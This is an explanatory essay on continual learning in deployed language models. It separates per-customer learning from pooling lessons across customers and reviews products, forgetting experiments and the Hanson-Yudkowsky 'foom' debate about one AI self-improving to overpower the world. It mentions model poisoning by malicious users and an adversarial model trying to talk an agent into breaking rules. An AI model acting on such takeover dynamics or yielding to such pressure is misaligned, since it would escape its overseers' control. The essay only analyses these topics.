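# Giving every deployed AI the ability to learn versus merging what they learn across customers

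## Frozen models and models that learn after release

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after an AI model's release. Most commercial language models have had little of it. A company finishes training a model before selling access to it, and six months later the model still has the same abilities it had on its first day. Many researchers and companies are trying to change this, and the term "continual learning" covers two different changes. A company could let every running copy of its model learn from its own work, so that a law firm's copy would get better at that firm's work and a hospital's copy at that hospital's. It could also merge what all the copies learn into a single model that everyone uses, so that the law firm and the hospital would benefit from each other's experience too.

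### Weights, context and copies

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The weights start out random. Transformer's early 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn* describes how training gradually adjusts them until the network produces useful output, and the model's knowledge then consists of their final values. Developers usually add further rounds of training, often based on human ratings, so that the model behaves well. Then they freeze the weights and release the model, so a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change them.

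Freezing a model's weights limits it but also protects it. If the weights changed with every piece of feedback, malicious users could train the model to be racist. Even well-meaning users would, with enough updates, wear away its original training, according to Transformer. Researchers call this wearing away catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights store old and new knowledge, so new training overwrites the old. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in large ones. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training data in with the new. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), calls forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, but it has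 no such product yet.

A frozen model can still learn within a conversation. Its context window, the text it can take in at one time, holds its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could learn a task from text in this window. Context windows have since grown much larger. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels. What a model learns this way lasts only while the text stays in the window, so the next conversation starts without it unless something saves it.

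A provider runs many copies of a model at once. An instance is one running copy, together with any notes or weight changes that belong to it, and a fleet is all the instances of one provider's model in use at a given time. The fleet serves many customers, meaning organisations or people whose data the provider keeps apart from one another's, and every customer starts from the same set of weights, the base model. When the provider replaces the base model with a better one, every customer who uses it gets the improvement at about the same time, and no customer's data has to be moved.

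### Where a lasting lesson can be stored

The simplest place to store what a system learns is text. The system writes a note ("this client wants figures in euros") and either puts it into the context window of later sessions or keeps it in a database and fetches it when it seems relevant. Fetching text this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020. The model's weights don't change. People can read, correct or delete a note, and Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* (September 2026) describes such methods as comparatively cheap, inspectable and reversible. However, the model has to process the same material again in every session, and a person or model has to be able to put the lesson into words.

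An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of an unchanged base model. The most popular kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A LoRA adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so a provider can store many of them. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and doubts that it can carry a large change of skill, because nobody could turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual with sticky notes. This is only an analogy, and experiments are needed to determine how much an adapter can hold.

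The remaining option, changing the full weights, leaves the most room for new skills but exposes the whole model to forgetting. Gradient Flow regards this as a problem of trust as much as of tools, because before a company lets a deployed model routinely alter itself, it needs good answers on privacy, poisoning (bad data that someone plants on purpose), testing for lost abilities, and how to undo a bad update.

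Some research designs fall between these options. Google's Titans architecture attaches to a frozen core a small memory module that changes its own weights during use in response to surprising input. Google's later Nested Learning work gives a network fast layers that update immediately and slow layers that stay stable. The researchers tested it on a model called HOPE with at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading commercial model. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such methods are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Notes and weights can also work together. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a method that puts task-specific lessons into optimised text so the weights can stay closer to the base model. On reasoning tasks,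 it needed as little as a third of the examples required by reinforcement learning on the weights alone, and it caused less forgetting.

### How the debate arose

Much of the public argument goes back to June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) explained why he expected transformative AI later than some of his guests did. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts, find clips worth posting and draft essays with him. He rated them five out of ten, which he found impressive, but they didn't get better with use. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. When he rewrote a bad paragraph, a model could make better suggestions for the next one, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

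He did not think written instructions were an adequate substitute. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving notes on what went wrong to a new student who has never touched the instrument. He thought no set of notes would ever be good enough. He concluded that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032.

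In the longer term, Patel expected that once models could learn at work, copies throughout the economy would be learning different jobs and, unlike people, could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". In effect, one AI would be learning every job in the world. He thought such a system might quite rapidly become a superintelligence, in function if not in design, without any further advance in algorithms, though he expected broken early versions to come first.

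That argument has two steps, and its conclusion depends mostly on the second. A copy that has only ever kept one company's books could become a superb bookkeeper, but the copies would have to share what they learn to produce a system that has learned every job.

In a reply to the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, put even odds on this kind of learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. In his scenario, the method is crude at first. The developer adds another round of training every week, and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. In another reply, Ryan Greenblatt thought that reinforcement learning could come to resemble the way people learn on the job. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but he saw both as differences of degree.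 He added that superintelligence might not follow so quickly if learning from few examples needs a great deal of computing power.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the problem was unsolved but denied that it was as big an obstacle as Patel claimed. He argued that even if models stayed at roughly their 2025 level, people would reorganise work around what the models could do, and the effect would still be transformational. He was also unpersuaded by Patel's saxophone analogy, because a model can keep notes millions of tokens long and write itself tools, and its user can restart it from the same state as often as they like. For Patel's complaint about style, he suggested saved examples, memory features and adapters, with occasional training of the whole system. He added that people need a lot of training too. By an estimate he found reasonable,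 they spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, and hardly anyone had put that much effort into teaching a model one job.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, was more dismissive. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that researchers find too attractive to leave alone. He expected that simply scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. He also preferred that companies not offer continual learning to the public. He wrote that their incentives are misaligned and that a fast, personal feedback loop into a company-owned system could lead to dystopian outcomes.

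These replies are strongest against the claim that a useful AI worker has to learn the way a person does, and much weaker against the claim about copies combining their lessons, which Mowshowitz quoted without discussing. People at the leading companies disagreed about how hard the underlying problem was. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

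In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel assumed that continual learning would arrive and asked what would follow. He imagined a base model that is updated every day from millions of work sessions. The leading company would pull further ahead, because more use would improve its model and a better model would attract more use. Customers would find it hard to leave, because switching providers would be like firing an employee with months of knowledge about the business. AI minds, which are now few and similar, would become more varied as they had different experiences.

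He conceded that he was "glossing over" the distinction between updating one user's set of weights and pooling all the separate versions back into the main model. Pooling might be technically harder, he wrote, but "in due time that too will be solved".

Some of Patel's predictions require only that each copy learns, while others depend on how much of that learning is merged. Customers get locked in even if every copy learns alone, and the serving costs that he expects to favour large organisations also concern separate copies. The leader's growing advantage, as he describes it, requires the lessons to flow back to the provider, but if they flow back too thoroughly, the copies will grow alike again and the variety of AI minds will be lost. A bank can also refuse to let its provider train on its sessions, even if the technical problem of pooling is solved. Patel foresaw refusals and expected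 companies to overcome them by offering discounts to customers who agree and withholding the best models from those who don't. That may well work on many customers, but whether they agree will depend on bargaining rather than engineering.

### What providers had shipped by December 2026

The best-known products that learn from use store their lessons as text. ChatGPT began saving facts about users in April 2024, mostly when they asked it to. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reviews past chats and selects what to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a much more capable version in June 2026. The new version revises memories as time passes, so that a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one, and users can read and correct a summary of what it has stored. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve the feature to free users to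 about a fifth of the earlier amount, which made it practical to offer them. Each memory is about one user and is for that user's own chats. The announcement describes no change to the model's weights.

Anthropic uses the same word for a feature aimed at businesses. Its Managed Agents service, which runs AI agents for developers, keeps memory in files, and several agents can share a store with different access rights, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. In May, Anthropic added dreaming as a research preview, according to its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that the process reads a memory store and, optionally, up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and stale entries, and writes a new store while leaving the old one intact. It also looks for patterns that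 no single agent could see, such as recurring mistakes or preferences shared across a team. Harvey, a legal AI company, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests, but Anthropic gives no starting rate, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Instances do learn from one another here, but the examples concern agents working for the same team or company, and that kind of sharing doesn't require any customer to see another's data.

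Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adjust Gemini models with LoRA adapters, according to Transformer. This changes the model's behaviour through weights, but a model that is trained only occasionally does not yet learn as it works.

The clearest case of full weights changing through use comes from the coding tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its model, Composer, on live work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for lost abilities and releases it if the results are good. One round takes about five hours. In comparisons with live users, Composer 1.5's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by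 3.13%. These gains are modest, but Cursor may not need large ones because it can repeat the process several times a day. Cursor's users all contribute to one general model, though the company was still exploring versions for particular organisations.

Gradient Flow counted more than 20 startups with some form of continual learning at the core of their business. In September 2026 it judged that memory and self-revised instructions were already arriving, while routine weight updates were still the harder step. It guessed that these updates would first take hold where work is plentiful and valuable and feedback is clear, which describes coding well.

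ChatGPT's memory keeps separate lessons for each user and merges nothing into the model, while Cursor's training loop merges everyone's lessons and keeps none for the individual user. A provider can therefore ship either upgrade without the other, and a rule that blocks one need not block both. Keeping customers' data apart would deprive Cursor's method of the data it needs. It is much less clear that it would stop a provider from releasing a base model that is better at learning. Each customer's instances could then start learning from that customer's own work in the same week worldwide, so capability might still rise everywhere at once.

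## The learning algorithm and the learned content: two separate upgrades

The phrase "the model learns from use" can mean either that what the model learns from one customer stays with that customer, or that it is merged with what the model learns from others. Some notation helps distinguish the two.

### Two operations

Take one instance and call it instance $i$. It has a state, $s_i$, which is everything about it that will affect how it does its next task: the weights of the base model, any adapter and any saved notes. It then does some work and meets experience, $e_i$, such as the documents it reads, the steps it tries and the corrections it receives. The learning algorithm, $U$, turns the old state and the new experience into the next state:

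$$s_i' = U(s_i, e_i)$$

The learned content is the difference between the old state and the new one. If $U$ is a routine for writing notes, the learned content is a few more lines of text. If $U$ trains an adapter, it is a change to the adapter's weights. In both cases, $U$ uses only this instance's state and experience, and changes only this instance.

Pooling is a different operation, $M$. It takes the states of many customers' instances, or the experiences behind them, and returns one state that everybody uses:

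$$s' = M(s_1, s_2, ..., s_n)$$

or, when it works from experience,

$$s' = M(e_1, e_2, ..., e_n)$$

Suppose 500 firms use the same accounting agent and each firm corrects its instance 40 times a month. With $U$ alone, each instance learns from its own 40 corrections. The shared model can learn from all 20,000 with $M$, but many of those will concern one firm's habits and be useless or even harmful to the other 499.

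The provider can ship $U$ without any customer's data, because $U$ is a procedure that receives its inputs only when a customer's instance runs it. A bank can run $U$ on its records inside its own account and keep the result there. $M$ can't run until something from at least two customers has reached the same place.

$U$ can include skills stored in a model's weights as well as program code. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from text, for example, came from training rather than explicit programming. A provider could likewise train a base model to take better notes or ask its supervisor more useful questions, and that skill would be part of $U$. A better test than whether something is code or weights is whether the provider could have built the new release if it had deleted every customer's records beforehand. If it could have, it has not run $M$. An algorithm that the provider tuned on its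 customers' results fails this test, even if the provider ships only the algorithm.

The two operations also have different effects on a learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of experience. A better $U$ makes the curve steeper, so each instance gains more from the same 40 corrections. Pooling moves each instance further along the curve, to the extent that other customers' experience is relevant to it. If the provider runs only $U$, a new customer's instance starts at the level of the base model, however much other instances have learned, but if the provider also pools, it starts with the benefit of their experience.

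### Four combinations

A provider can ship either operation, both or neither.

| Combination | What happens to a lesson from one customer's work | What the provider must collect across customers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | It disappears when the session ends | Nothing | A frozen model with no saved memory |
| $U$ only | It stays with that customer | Nothing | ChatGPT's memory; an adapter for one hospital |
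| $M$ only | It reaches everyone at the next release, including the customer it came from | Experience from many customers | Cursor's retraining of its coding model |
| Both | It changes that customer's instance straight away and can reach everyone later | States or experience from many customers | The AI that Patel imagines, which learns every job in the economy |

In the $M$-only row, the provider does the learning, by retraining the model. The deployed copies stay fixed between releases, so a programmer who corrects the model on Monday morning may see the same mistake again an hour later.

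A provider that does both has to decide, whenever $M$ produces a new base model, what to do with everything the customers' instances have learned on top of the old one. Neither operation raises this problem alone. Notes carry over fairly well, because the new model can read them. An adapter fits only one set of weights, so the provider may have to retrain it. If the provider replaces every instance with the shared state, each customer loses whatever the merged model did not keep.

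One provider can also be in several rows at once. It might run both operations for a start-up that agreed to share its sessions and only $U$ for a bank that refused.

### Hard cases

Learning within a context window belongs in the row for neither, because it ends with the conversation and $U$ has to make a lasting change. The boundary is less clear when sessions are very long. If a company has an agent do all its bookkeeping in one session that stays open for three months, what the agent learns in the first week still affects its work in the twelfth. It makes sense to count that as a fragile form of $U$, since closing the session would erase everything the agent learned.

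A saved-memory feature is $U$ only, because the notes are part of the instance's state. Some people would reserve the word "learning" for changes to weights, and Patel uses his saxophone example to argue that notes are a poor substitute. That may be true, but it would only make saved memory a weak version of $U$. Notes can also be used for $M$. If a provider read all its customers' saved notes and wrote the most useful ones into the instructions that every instance receives, it would be pooling without training anything.

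Retraining on user feedback is only $M$, however often it happens. Even with the five-hour cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe at Cursor, a customer's copy learns nothing between releases. If a provider ran the same cycle on one company's sessions and gave the result only to that company, it would be running $U$ with the same training code.

Federated learning belongs in the row for both. Several hospitals each train a copy of a model on their own patients' records, then send the resulting weight changes, but not the records, to a coordinator that combines them. Each hospital runs $U$ when it trains its copy, and the coordinator then runs $M$ on the results. The weight changes are learned content that comes from the patients' records, just as a written summary would, so combining them is pooling even though the records never leave the hospitals. To forbid federated learning, a contract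 would therefore have to cover anything a model learns from the records, not only the export of the records themselves.

The last case is a large company whose employees all share a single learning copy. If 50,000 people correct that copy, each benefits from the others' corrections, which looks like pooling to an employee. From the provider's side it is only $U$, because the company is one customer and nothing learned there reaches another customer. Whether an operation counts as $M$ depends on where the boundary around a customer is drawn, and here it is drawn where the provider has promised to keep data apart.

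The boundary between customers won't always be the one that matters most. A law firm may act for two competing manufacturers and owe each of them secrecy. The AI provider treats the firm as a single customer, but if all its lawyers share one copy of the AI, that copy could carry what it learned on one client's case into the other's. The firm would then need to isolate each client's data internally, and the provider's promise to keep the firm's data away from other firms wouldn't do that.

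There is also an economic reason to expect large shared copies. If a company's lessons have to go into the full weights, the provider must run a separate version of the model for that company. A model uses its chips efficiently only when it is writing many pieces of text at once. Patel's rough estimate for DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, is more than 2,400 at a time. A big company's staff and agents could keep a private version that busy, but an individual with a private version might pay a hundred times as much for computing to do the same work, or more. So in the near term, full-weight learning for a single customer is likely to be limited to large customers, while individuals and small firms use notes and adapters. A large company also has far more experience to learn from, so it would lose less than a small one by refusing to pool its lessons with other customers.

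### The 2008 debate over content and architecture

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long argument that depended on a similar distinction. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that within weeks it would go from unnoticed to more powerful than the rest of the world. They called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and some later material.

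Hanson defined a system's content as its small modular features, and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. Learned content is a kind of content in his sense, and $U$ is closest to architecture, but the two distinctions match only loosely. When Yudkowsky asked him about human babies, Hanson replied that babies are born with both a good architecture and a lot of content, because their genes encode what sorts of patterns to look for. By that standard, a base model's trained skill at taking notes would count as content, although here it is part of $U$.

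Hanson expected AI to improve mainly by accumulating content that many developers shared. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he understood earlier than almost anyone what they would look like, but his team did not get far ahead of the rest of the industry. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had improved only a minor part of the work, because they made it easier to copy and paste a sentence but did not improve the brain that had to think of it.

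On 3 December Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson seemed to expect a varied population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills and improve together, though he warned that he might have got Hanson wrong. He thought such trade would be very difficult, because AIs of different designs would store what they knew in different forms. He pointed out that a programmer could get a database of chess games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug into a new program. The new program would have to learn again from the examples. He thought even two AIs running the same code would struggle. If each saw an apple for the first time, formed its own concept of it and built further ideas on that concept, their thoughts would be "written in a different language".

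In the notation above, Yudkowsky was much more sceptical about running $M$ on states than on experiences. He wrote that cheaper computing would make it easier to share the data and let each AI do its own learning. He made an exception for AIs of a single design, which might trade learned content if their makers had built them to do so. Instances in one provider's fleet share a design and start from the same weights, so they are the best candidates for this exception.

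Hanson replied on 6 December that almost every technology starts in a confusing variety of forms and then settles on a few. He argued that academic researchers neglected compatibility because they wanted to write papers, but that commercial developers would adopt common standards. Groups that shared their improvements would usually beat loners who started from scratch. The next day he wrote that the main disagreement was about "locality", meaning whether growth would happen inside one project or across many. He thought the answer depended on how powerful architecture was and how quickly people could find new insights about it. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world. In his experience, AI researchers kept reinventing a few architectures while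 their systems had far too little content.

Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume records what is probably Yudkowsky's best reply. He argued that showing that content matters isn't enough, because there could be "master tricks" for acquiring content faster, such as the scientific method. Hanson answered that, according to a large literature on innovation, most progress comes from many small gains. A much better $U$ would be a master trick, so the same disagreement applies to AI models that learn at work.

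Hanson did allow for one large jump in the past. He thought that people had outstripped chimpanzees because they could accumulate knowledge that used to be lost at each death, and he asked whether anything else that was still being lost might one day accumulate too. What a frozen model works out in a session is an obvious candidate. But the human jump he described came from passing knowledge from one person to another. On his account, $U$ would give AI models the ability to retain what they learn, which individual animals have always had, and the bigger gain would come from $M$.

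### How the debate has aged

Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had settled part of the argument in his favour. It used a single neural network and no human games, and it became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that the program had become stronger by discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go. This should not have happened if accumulated content were the main obstacle to rapid progress.

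AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a better learner can do without other people's content when it can generate its own experience. It could play as many games as it needed, and the rules of Go determined the winner of each. A hospital's instance can't find out which claims an insurer will reject by playing against itself. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that people pick up such facts from one another, and that it would be dangerous to assume a much faster learner could not absorb them quickly too. He may be right about the speed, but an instance can absorb only the facts it can access, and if they are in another hospital's records, it needs something like $M$ to reach them.

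On the question of sharing, events have mostly favoured Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's predictions written some 15 years later, calls him the clear winner. AI developers converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the Transformer. They routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. If two image generators share a design and training data, a developer can average their weights to get a meaningful blend of the two. The review favours Yudkowsky on Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts entered by hand. Hanson had thought it promising, but modern AI systems don't use it.

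The reviewer added that people were still exchanging content on behalf of AI systems, which were not yet agent-like enough to do it themselves. This is out of date, since agents on Anthropic's service can now write to a memory store that other agents read. Yudkowsky had said that even two AIs with the same code would need a special language for sharing knowledge. Language models can use ordinary English for much of this sharing, at least for lessons they can put into words.

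The same review also reports that an improvement to the Transformer helps with speech, images and text alike, and that other developers can adopt it. Yudkowsky had expected improvements in an AI's design to stay with that AI because they would not fit any other. Learning algorithms have instead spread about as easily as learned content, so a better $U$ would probably reach rival providers eventually, as well as the customers of the company that found it.

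Yudkowsky imagined a sudden improvement in design that one AI would keep to itself, while Hanson imagined improvements that spread widely but come mostly in small pieces. A large AI provider today is not quite in either situation, because if it found a much better $U$, it could send the whole improvement to every customer in the same week.

The distinction between $U$ and $M$ doesn't determine how much customers would gain. That depends on how much can be learned from one customer's experience, and on whether a single learning algorithm can be good at everything. Hanson doubted the latter in a post on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen a choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He argued that to be much better at learning, a project would have to become better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.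 If he is right, a note-taking method that works well for contract lawyers may do little for radiologists, and a provider might have to study customers' results in each field to learn what works there. It could then still ship $U$ without customers' data, but it would have trouble building a good $U$ without that data.

Language models are a partial counterexample. The same model can pick up a translation task, a filing convention or a programming style from a few examples in its context window, without a separate mechanism built for each. That ability came from training on a vast amount of human writing, so it doesn't show that architecture can do without content. But a provider can get a broad learning ability largely from public text, before any customer has used the product. The harder test is work that people rarely write down, where an instance may have little to learn from except what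 its own customer shows it.

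## How an instance can learn from one customer alone

An instance can learn from its own customer's work by writing notes, training its weights or doing both. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper on measuring how agents learn from experience, counts all three as continual learning.

### Turning feedback into notes

A useful note starts with a finished piece of work and some sign of whether it went well. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much a frozen model gains from such notes. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used. Their agent did customer service for a simulated bank. Another model played a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent passed a task if the bank's database ended up in the right state. Nobody told the agent the bank's rules, so it had to look for them in about 700 policy documents.

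When a conversation ends, the agent receives feedback and gets one more turn to reflect on it. It writes a rule of the form "WHEN a customer wants X and behaves like Y, THEN do Z." It files the rule under a question that a later agent might ask, and it is instructed not to save names or account numbers. In later conversations, the agent searches the saved rules before it acts and decides whether the ones it finds fit. It can't save anything during a conversation, because it might save a mistake it is confident about.

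Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times, going through the whole list before starting again. One agent had no memory, one was told only whether it had succeeded, and one also saw the correct actions after each failure. Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, passed 6.4% of its attempts without memory, 10.3% when told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with corrections. These averages understate the eventual gain because they include the first attempts, before the agent had any feedback on the task. With corrections, Sonnet passed 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Mistral solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory.

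On its first attempts at tasks, the agent did about as well as it did without memory, even though its store held rules from dozens of other tasks by the end of its first pass through the list. Tablan and colleagues suspect that this is because most tasks in the benchmark depend on separate rules. Even so, the experiment shows that the agent improved at situations it had already met, but not that it improved at banking in general. The feedback was also always correct and immediate, and each version of the experiment ran only once.

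Learned rules sometimes caused mistakes too. After passing a task, Mistral passed it again on the next attempt 88% of the time when it learned from verdicts, but only 65% when it learned from corrections. A rule general enough to be useful can also seem to fit a situation that only looks similar.

Notes can remain useful after a customer replaces the model that wrote them. When Sonnet used the rules Mistral had stored, it passed 31.4% of its attempts, up from 24.8%. Mistral passed 28.9% with Sonnet's rules, more than with its own. A customer could therefore change models and keep much of what the old instance had learned. This weakens Patel's prediction that continual learning will lock customers in, at least where the lessons are in notes the customer is free to take.

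*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, goes further and argues that notes could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The model would always keep a short list of things to remember in its context window, and write detailed documentation to look up when needed. Good notes are hard to write because the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, then guess how that copy will respond to a few words about it. Some models also give their notes too much weight and mention them where they are irrelevant.

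A provider could train a model to do this better. The essay sketches a method that its author had not tested. The model finishes a task and writes notes, a fresh copy uses them on other tasks, and the model is rewarded according to how well the copy does. Some of those tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learned when to ignore a note, and long notes would lower the reward. The provider would need only practice tasks, not any customer's work.

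An instance that learns by keeping notes eventually runs out of room for them. In the essay's example, a model has a context window of a million tokens, needs half of it for the current task and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each task. At ten tasks a day, it fills the other half in 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day, filling that half takes 500 days, and by then the provider will probably have released a model that has a longer window or condenses old notes better.

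### Turning feedback into weights

Training can start from the same conversations and feedback. Suppose that one of a model's weight matrices, $W$, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. A LoRA adapter leaves $W$ alone and adds two thin matrices: $B$, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. For an input $x$, that part of the network now computes

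$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together have 131,072 weights, 1/128 as many as $W$. The number 16 is the adapter's rank, and an adapter with a higher rank can store more changes.

*CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an adapter while the model is in use. The customer's software sends messages to the model as usual, and the system saves each conversation in a temporary store with a score for how well it went. Meanwhile, a separate process draws conversations from the store at random, adjusts the adapter to make successful behaviour more likely, and loads the new version into the running model.

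Some popular training methods have a model attempt the same task repeatedly and compare the results. A company can't ask a customer to make the same complaint many times, so Fallah and colleagues keep each conversation in the store and use it for several updates.

The system was tested on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 100 scenarios. Qwen had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, adapting its attacks as Qwen improved. Without learning, Qwen kept to the rules 27.2% of the time. Adding examples from earlier scenarios to its context didn't help, with a rate of 24.1%. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, gave 49.0%.

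A method called SDPO did best, at 75.2%. It uses two versions of the model, only one of which can see the feedback on an attempt, and trains the other to respond more like it. This lets the model learn from the content of the feedback as well as from the score. SDPO also averaged 61.2% on scenarios the model had not yet trained on, so the improvement was more than memorisation. Its performance on earlier scenarios fell 4.2 percentage points from its best level, compared with 8.9 points for the model that had examples in its context.

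Training can become unstable if the temporary store keeps conversations for too long. With another reinforcement-learning method, results improved when the system kept each conversation for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. By then the model was learning from the behaviour of an earlier, very different version of itself. An adapter is also harder to correct than a note. A provider can go back to an earlier version of the adapter, but can't easily find and delete a single bad lesson.

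### Why new lessons damage old ones

Catastrophic forgetting follows from the training objective. Let $L_i$ be the model's error on lesson $i$. Training on lesson 20 alone changes the weights to reduce $L_{20}$, and nothing in the calculation keeps $L_1$ to $L_{19}$ small.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the damage with very simple lessons. They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when its temperature falls below −10 °C, and trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on 20 of them one after another. For each fact, they trained a new adapter and merged it into the model's weights before starting the next. One version of the training data repeated the fact in two fixed formats, and another contained 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions with answers and consequences of the fact.

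After training the model on the last fact, the researchers asked new questions about the first 19. One question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on repeated statements and 46% after training on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. So even with varied examples, the model got most questions about earlier facts wrong after learning only 20 sentences.

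In a further experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the training data for each stage separately. Whether the model remembered the first fact depended mainly on how they taught the later ones.

| Training data for the original fact | Correct answers about it after ten repetitive lessons | Correct answers about it after ten varied lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
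| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

A customer therefore can't protect an important lesson just by teaching it carefully, because careless training later can still ruin it. Part of the difference may be due to update size, since repeating one sentence changed the weights more than training on varied examples did.

The model retained traces of some of the facts it had forgotten. O'Neill and colleagues looked at cases where the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. Learning had raised the probability it gave to the original sentence, and typically about 69% of that increase remained. More than two thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact, so the model may have lost the ability to retrieve the earlier fact more than the fact itself. But the researchers did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers.

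They also tried to keep the lessons apart by penalising each new adapter for changing the weights in the same directions as earlier ones. The overlap between adapters fell by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%. This suggests that overlap of this kind was not the main problem.

Most worryingly, the lessons also damaged abilities unrelated to the invented facts. After 20 lessons with varied examples, the model's score on a 100-question test of mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Safety training is stored in the same weights, so it may be at risk too. Yet with the relevant fact back in its prompt, the damaged model correctly answered 77.4% of the questions about using the facts, so a note in the prompt is clearly the better choice for plain facts.

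This experiment was a hard test because it used a small model and mixed no old examples in with the new ones. Fallah and colleagues saw much less forgetting, perhaps partly because their system kept training on recent conversations. They were also teaching a single kind of behaviour, while O'Neill and colleagues taught 20 separate facts.

### Using context, weights or both

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two kinds of learning directly. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments, ranging from repairing a software library to measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory. In each environment, the agent worked through a series of related tasks. The researchers scored it on each task before it could learn from that task, so the scores measured whether earlier work helped with new work. The banking experiment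 had mostly failed to show such a benefit.

For learning through context, the agent carried full records of its past attempts from task to task. For learning through weights, the researchers trained an adapter with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, which has the agent try a task several times and reinforces the attempts that scored above average. The table gives success rates for the context method with the best overall average, which kept one successful attempt per task until its space ran out.

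| Environment | No learning | Context only | GRPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a software library | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| Fixing database queries | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

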